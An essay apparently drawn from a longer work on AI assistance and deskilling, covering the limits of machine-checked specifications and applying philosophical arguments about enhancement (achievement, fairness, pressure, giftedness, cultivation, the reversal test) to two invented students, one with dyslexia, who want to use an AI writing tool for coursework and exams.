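People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls this the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and an AI proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deleted every name would also meet that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

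The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case, because mathematicians had studied it for more than 160 years and experts had already examined the formal version. Software rarely has such a well-known specification. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. That guarantee is valuable, but it does not ensure that the compressed file is any smaller, since a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also meet it.

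Machine checking can still cover much more than pure mathematics. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero translated working cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems write proofs that it was correct (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026). Lean checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so people no longer need to follow the proofs, though somebody has to make sure that the translation is faithful and the specification describes what the code should do.

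Most work that people give to AI has no such checker. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and other open-ended outputs often have no single correct answer to check against. No program can prove that the stroke patient's letter says what she wanted to tell her landlord, or that a business plan is wise. Another AI system can review the letter or the plan, perhaps better than a tired person would, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

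Even in mathematics, people need expertise to judge formal statements. Today's number theorists learned what a statement means partly by trying to prove things themselves. If AI finds most of the proofs, their successors may get less of that practice, as Bainbridge warned would happen to later operators of automated plants. Teachers could ask students to find a flaw planted in a formal statement, although nobody knows yet whether that would teach them as much as struggling with a proof.

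## The moral arguments about enhancement, applied to AI help

A school that wants its students to keep practising a skill has to decide who may use AI, and for what. Suppose Ruth, who has dyslexia, and Owen, who doesn't, ask their history teacher if they can use the same AI writing tool, which turns rough notes into finished prose. They want it for their coursework and, later, for the exam. As in the earlier invented example, Ruth's writing scores 40 without the tool and 75 with it, and Owen's scores 60 and 85. After some months of letting the tool write for them, Ruth scores 5 points lower without it than similar students who never had it, and Owen scores 10 points lower.

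The line between therapy and enhancement has little moral weight by itself, so a teacher who uses it to say yes to Ruth and no to Owen needs a further reason. Critics of enhancement have offered several, mostly with drugs and genetic modification in mind.

### Achievement

One argument is that success matters because it exercises a person's own ability:

1. Some activities have value because they exercise the ability of the person who does them.
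2. When a drug or tool produces the success, the person's own ability does not.
3. So success with the drug or tool lacks that value.

*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) gives the example of a person who reaches the summit of Mount Everest by helicopter. They get the same view as a climber but miss most of what makes being there worthwhile. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) describes a baseball player who hits seventy home runs on steroids. Sandel writes that as the drugs do more, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist".

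Premise 2, that the drug or tool produces the success, is mostly false for stimulants, since a chess player on modafinil still has to find his own moves. Chess officials ban the drug anyway. At the 2008 Chess Olympiad in Dresden, they asked the grandmaster Vassily Ivanchuk to take a drug test after he lost a game. He stormed out, and they treated his refusal as confirmation of doping. Mihailov and Savulescu argue that the evidence does not justify such rules, which risk creating a culture of suspicion. Premise 2 does hold for a player who copies a computer's moves, because the computer found them.

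Whether premise 2 holds for a chatbot depends on how a person uses it. Bostrom and Roache quote the bioethicist Leon Kass, who objects that people can see how practice improves them, while a drug acts on someone who "plays no role at all". A chatbot's help comes in words, so Owen can see what it changed in his paragraph and ask why, as he could with a teacher's corrections. But if he hands in the new paragraph without reading it, he has played a smaller role than a student on Ritalin.

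The usual reply is that premise 1 covers only some activities. Bostrom and Roache point out that people catch a bus when jogging would do them more good, and hire gardeners when they could do the gardening themselves. A patient wants the right diagnosis and won't think less of it because software spotted the tumour. Exams and chess games have little point apart from the ability they exercise or reveal. Some tasks serve both purposes. For example, a trainee doctor's diagnosis has to be right for the patient, but it is also practice for the trainee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even where premise 1 holds, the argument shows only that unaided success has a value that assisted success lacks. Assisted success may have other merits.

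According to the encyclopedia, when a shortcut lets people get results without the practice behind them, an institution can either prohibit the shortcut or find another way to judge the practice. To choose, it has to know what the practice is for, so Ruth and Owen's teacher must decide why she set the essay. If she wants them to practise writing, the argument counts against the tool for both of them, because neither practises while the tool writes. If she wants them to explain the causes of the First World War, the achievement is still theirs when the tool tidies their sentences, but not when it chooses the causes. Ruth's dyslexia doesn't change either conclusion.

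### Fairness

Sometimes the complaint comes from the people who didn't have the help:

1. Some people can get the drug or tool and others cannot.
2. It helps its users in a competition, where one person's gain is another's loss.
3. It is unfair for people to win a competition through better access to help.
4. So it is unfair to allow the drug or tool.

Greely and colleagues compare study drugs to a calculator that only some students may use in a maths test. They suggest that schools could remove the unfairness by giving every student free access to the drugs, as some schools already provide computers in exam week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the International Olympic Committee did something similar at the Sydney Olympics when it provided all teams with a new type of fast swimsuit.

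Premise 1, unequal access, is true of prescription stimulants, which students without a prescription have to buy illegally. It is less true of chatbots, since only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, according to OpenAI. Paying users get more, though, and Erler and Müller warn that people also differ in how well they use such technology. Training can reduce those differences but may not remove them.

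Premise 2 depends on what Bostrom and Roache call positional goods, which are valuable to the people who have them because others lack them. If everyone grew three inches taller, nobody would be better off. Intelligence is partly positional, because clever people compete better for jobs, but a cleverer population would also understand more and solve more of its problems. AI help is similarly mixed, since it can help someone win a place at a selective university, which is a positional good, or get a correct diagnosis, which is valuable even if everyone else gets one too.

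Sandel rejects the argument that enhancement is unfair in sport, because some athletes have always had better genes than others and nobody calls that unfair. His reply doesn't apply as well to exams, because an exam is supposed to show differences in candidates' abilities, wherever those came from, and not which candidates have a better AI subscription.

Another reply is that help may narrow the gap between strong and weak. Bostrom and Roache expect this of biomedical enhancers, although the evidence on stimulants is mixed. AI has helped novices most in some jobs, but in one experiment with logic puzzles it widened the gap. In the invented scores, Ruth gains more than Owen:

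| Who has the tool | Ruth | Owen | Owen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Only Owen | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Only Ruth | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Both | 75 | 85 | 10 |

If Ruth and Owen both use the tool, Owen's lead falls from 20 points to 10. Whether that is fairer depends on what the marks are for. In a writing competition, Owen is 20 points better, and the tool hides half of that difference. In a history course, his lead in writing shouldn't have counted for much anyway. If only Ruth uses the tool, she comes out 15 points ahead, and Owen can fairly object if part of the mark is for prose.

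### Pressure

A person can also lose out by refusing help that everyone else accepts:

1. Once enough people use a drug or tool, those who refuse it fall behind.
2. Falling behind costs them so much that they are not really free to refuse.
3. People should not have to accept the risks of a drug or tool to avoid that cost.
4. So others' use of it can wrong the people who would rather not.

Greely and colleagues favour letting adults use enhancing drugs. They reject the objections that such use is cheating, unnatural or a form of drug abuse, but they remain concerned about safety, fairness and freedom from coercion. They note that the United States can legally order its soldiers to take medication for the sake of their performance. Competition with enhanced classmates or colleagues could also coerce people indirectly.

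Their policy would generally stop schools and employers from requiring enhancers, with exceptions for particular jobs where the gain in safety is large. They imagine an extremely safe drug that lets surgeons save more patients, and ask whether it would be wrong to require it for risky operations. They also want more research, public education, guidelines from professional bodies, and limited changes to the law. They don't trust the market to resolve these issues, and they don't think schools and employers are neutral, because enhancers could raise the test scores and productivity by which others judge these institutions.

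Premise 1, that people who refuse fall behind, is weak for stimulants because the drugs do so little, although students who overrate them may still feel pressure to take them. It is stronger for AI wherever employers reward the amount of work people produce. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google researchers, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may raise expectations about how fast and how much people work until they need AI to keep up. They think this could also exhaust people and undo some of the gains in productivity. This is a prediction, but it is plausible.

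The risks in premise 3 are different for AI. A stimulant can cause headaches or keep a person awake, while a writing tool may weaken a worker's writing skills. She may not notice this milder-sounding harm, and her employer has little reason to care about it if she is about to leave. Erler and Müller, writing about headsets that monitor attention, reply that employers already make staff attend training to improve their performance. That comparison works better for a tool that teaches than for one that does the worker's job for her, because training should make her more employable and substitution may make her less so.

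Suppose a teacher ranks a class of students who all write as well as Owen. If one student refuses the tool while the others use it, he scores 60, they score 85, and he comes last. If everybody uses it, they all score 85 and nobody gains a place, but each of them later writes 10 points worse than if they had all practised. They would be better off if nobody used the tool, but no student can bring that about by refusing alone, which is a good reason for a rule that binds the whole class. The same reasoning would not justify forbidding doctors to use a tool that made their letters to patients clearer, because patients would gain even if no doctor got ahead of another.

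Ruth may face a different kind of pressure. If the school assumes the tool compensates for her dyslexia, it may stop paying for the lessons that help her read and spell. She could then find it hard to refuse the tool even if nobody else in the class had it.

### Giftedness

Sandel thinks that arguments about fairness and freedom miss the main problem. Even if a genetic treatment for stronger muscles were safe and available to everyone, he would still object to healthy people using it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

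1. People's talents are partly gifts, and people ought to appreciate them as gifts.
2. Enhancement expresses a drive to master nature, including human nature, which undermines that appreciation.
3. So enhancement is objectionable even when it is safe, fair and freely chosen.

Sandel is thinking mainly of parents who want to choose their children's traits. He says parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He sees healing a sick child as different because it lets the child's natural capacities flourish. Unlike the arguments from achievement and pressure, his argument therefore relies on the line between therapy and enhancement.

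Bostrom and Roache find this unconvincing. Sandel gives no evidence that parents would love an enhanced child less, and parents already shape their children by reading to them and disciplining them. Sandel accepts that parents have a duty to help children develop their talents, and he worries about those who push too hard. But then he needs to explain why changing a child's genes is wrong when years of coaching may not be.

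Premise 2 has some force against a healthy person who takes stimulants because he won't accept the limits of his own attention, but it fits AI help poorly. Sandel considers the worry that enhancement makes people less responsible for what they do, and decides that the deeper danger is "hyperagency", an excess of control. Most worries about AI are of the first kind. When Owen has the tool write his essay, he leaves his talents unused rather than trying to remake himself. The premise would apply better to a father who kept his daughter at an AI tutor all day, though he could do the same with human tutors.

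It is also unclear whether Sandel's exemption for healing covers Ruth. The tool doesn't cure her dyslexia, but it may let her talent for history flourish, which is the feature of healing that Sandel praises. It could do the same for Owen if he has good ideas and writes clumsily, so the exemption gives no clear reason to treat them differently. Sandel's remark that athletes and artists have an obligation to cultivate their talents seems more useful, because it bears on what Owen fails to do.

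### Cultivation of abilities

Ferdman develops that thought into an argument about AI:

1. Living well consists partly in developing and using certain core human capacities.
2. People develop them through long practice, usually with others who teach them and value them.
3. AI that takes over many everyday activities removes opportunities for this practice.
4. Most people cannot make up for the loss by willpower alone.
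5. So society has a duty to provide surroundings in which people can develop these capacities.

The capacities include reasoning, moral judgement, friendship, creativity and the will to persist at something difficult. They are broader than basic cognitive abilities such as working memory. Ferdman also distinguishes them from particular skills, such as basket-weaving or even coding, which people may lose without harm. But losing the ability to think things through would damage a person's life whatever her job.

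Surroundings can invite people to use these capacities, as a library invites people to read. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile environments" when they offer few such invitations and discourage people from looking for others. The scheduling app Sunsama fits a user's tasks into free slots, moves them when something overruns, and reminds her to take a break. Ferdman fears that someone who relies on such AI assistants will become "a plan-follower rather than a plan-former". One app like this is harmless if she makes plans in the rest of her life, and Ferdman agrees that a washing machine simply saves drudgery. Ferdman worries about the total effect when AI takes over writing, planning, navigation and decisions at once.

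Premise 4, that willpower isn't enough, is the most original part of the argument. People learn to value a capacity by getting better at it. Someone who has only written with a chatbot may not know what she would gain by writing well, so she has little reason to try. If most people around her are the same, she will also have trouble finding anyone to teach her. Most of the Chinese schoolchildren preferred chatbots that gave quick answers to tools that taught, which supports this premise, at least for teenagers.

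Premise 3 needs more evidence. Ferdman cites the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results could have other explanations, and a survey in which workers described their own thinking. Experiments have found losses in particular skills, such as solving equations, but none has shown that AI users become worse at reasoning in general or at friendship. The argument hardly applies to stimulants, which don't deprive people of practice.

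Writing the essay may be one of Owen's few chances to work out what he thinks, and the tool takes that chance away. If spelling uses up most of Ruth's effort in every subject, she has had little practice in arguing about history, and the tool may give her more. The same software could then hinder Owen's development and help Ruth's. This difference doesn't quite match the line between therapy and enhancement, because a student who recently moved from another country and is still learning the language may be in Ruth's position without having any impairment.

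### The reversal test

Ferdman begins with Socrates' warning, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken people's memories. Socrates may have been right, but hardly anyone would give up writing for a better memory. Perhaps people who worry about AI are also too attached to the abilities they happen to have now.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check for this attachment. They call it status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of each group chose what they already had, and only about 6% chose what the other group had.

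The test is to ask anyone who thinks raising some ability would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Few levels can be best in this way, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people happened to be at one. They need a reason to believe this, and if they have none, bias is a likely explanation for their view.

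Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons for leaving a trait as it is. Evolution may already have found the best level, the change may take too much money or effort, it may be too risky, or it may do nothing for people who already exist. They think all four fail for intelligence, but they don't claim that the test supports every enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. They also say that Sandel's view may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

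People usually apply the test to those who oppose a gain, but it also works for those who are unconcerned about a loss. Suppose an accountant says he doesn't mind having forgotten how to calculate tax on fixed assets, because software now does it. We can ask him whether he would welcome the skill back if regaining it took no effort or expense. The skill was worthless to him if he wouldn't care, but if he would be glad to have it, he should weigh its loss against whatever the software gave him.

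It doesn't follow that he should have kept the skill, because in reality it isn't free. Suppose he would need to practise for two hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and the software fails once in ten years:

Practice for each time he needs the skill = 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 hours

He can sensibly let the skill go even if he would be pleased to have it back. For a pilot, whose passengers could die, the skill might be well worth 1,000 hours.

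The test also raises a problem for the other side. A teacher who says that AI must not make students' writing any worse would probably have liked them to write better before chatbots existed. The school didn't spend more hours on writing because students also needed time for science and sport. The old standard was therefore a compromise, and a new tool that takes little time may be a reason to change it somewhat.

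Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, in which a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But then the higher intelligence is good, and it would have been good to use the gene therapy even without the poison.

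The example is awkward for anyone who thinks the line between therapy and enhancement matters morally. The treatment restores normal function while the poison lasts but takes people beyond normal function once the poison has gone, and nobody has a reason to reverse the treatment at that moment.

The test is harder to apply to skills than to the gene therapy in the example, which needs no upkeep. Suppose chatbots lower students' writing scores by 10 points and a school adds an hour-long weekly lesson that raises them by 10. If the chatbots disappeared, the school might reasonably drop the lesson so that students could spend that hour on something else. But the test does rule out a double standard about the gains themselves. If the lesson would raise Ruth from 40 to 50 and Owen from 60 to 70, someone who welcomes her gain and objects to his has to explain why 60 is the best score for Owen.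 Her gain may be more urgent, which is a reason to help her first when teachers are short of time.

### Coursework and the exam

For most coursework, the teacher can give Ruth and Owen the same rule. If an assignment is meant to teach writing, both should write a draft themselves and then compare it with the tool's version. If it is meant to teach history, both can use the tool for spelling and phrasing but should not hand in an argument it generated. Ruth's diagnosis matters for other decisions, such as how much extra time and teaching she gets and who pays for that support. The teacher should also tell them early what the exam will allow, so that they can practise without the tool if it will be banned.

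Exams are a harder case because candidates compete, and because strangers use the certificate to judge what each candidate can do. Greely and colleagues suggest starting from the laws on test accommodations, such as extra time for candidates with disabilities. These laws already address two of the main questions, which are when help makes a result invalid and when a candidate should disclose the help.

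A good accommodation removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with what the exam measures. One way to check is to see how much the same help would do for candidates who don't face the obstacle. Suppose Ruth and Owen know equally much history. These invented marks, out of 100, are for a history exam that gives no marks for style:

| Tool allowed | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 |
| One that corrects spelling and phrasing | 70 | 72 |
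| One that also supplies facts and arguments | 90 | 90 |

Without a tool, Ruth's mark understates what she knows by about 20 points. The tool that corrects her prose restores nearly all of those points and has almost no effect on Owen's mark. The examiners could let everybody use it without needing to know who has dyslexia. The more powerful tool also makes the two marks equal, but a candidate who knew no history would get 90 with it, so no diagnosis could justify allowing it.

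The line between therapy and enhancement becomes decisive when the examiners can't treat everyone alike. Suppose 20 of the 100 marks are for clear prose. The tool would then help Owen with something the exam is meant to measure, so the examiners have a reason to refuse it to him. They could still let Ruth use it, mark her only on the other 80, and say so on her certificate. To do this they need a rule about who qualifies, and they can check a diagnosis, just as an insurer can check for a hormone deficiency. The same rule would be useful if the school had only a few secure laptops.

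The rule would still be rough. A boy who spells just well enough not to be diagnosed may lose nearly as many marks as Ruth and have nearly as good a reason to want the tool. If examiners can find a version of the tool that doesn't affect what they are measuring, they can help him too by allowing it for everyone.

Ruth's diagnosis doesn't entitle her to use the tool in a spelling test, even though spelling is what she finds hardest. An employer would take a mark of 95 to mean that she can spell. If the job doesn't require her to spell unaided, the employer should stop asking for the test.
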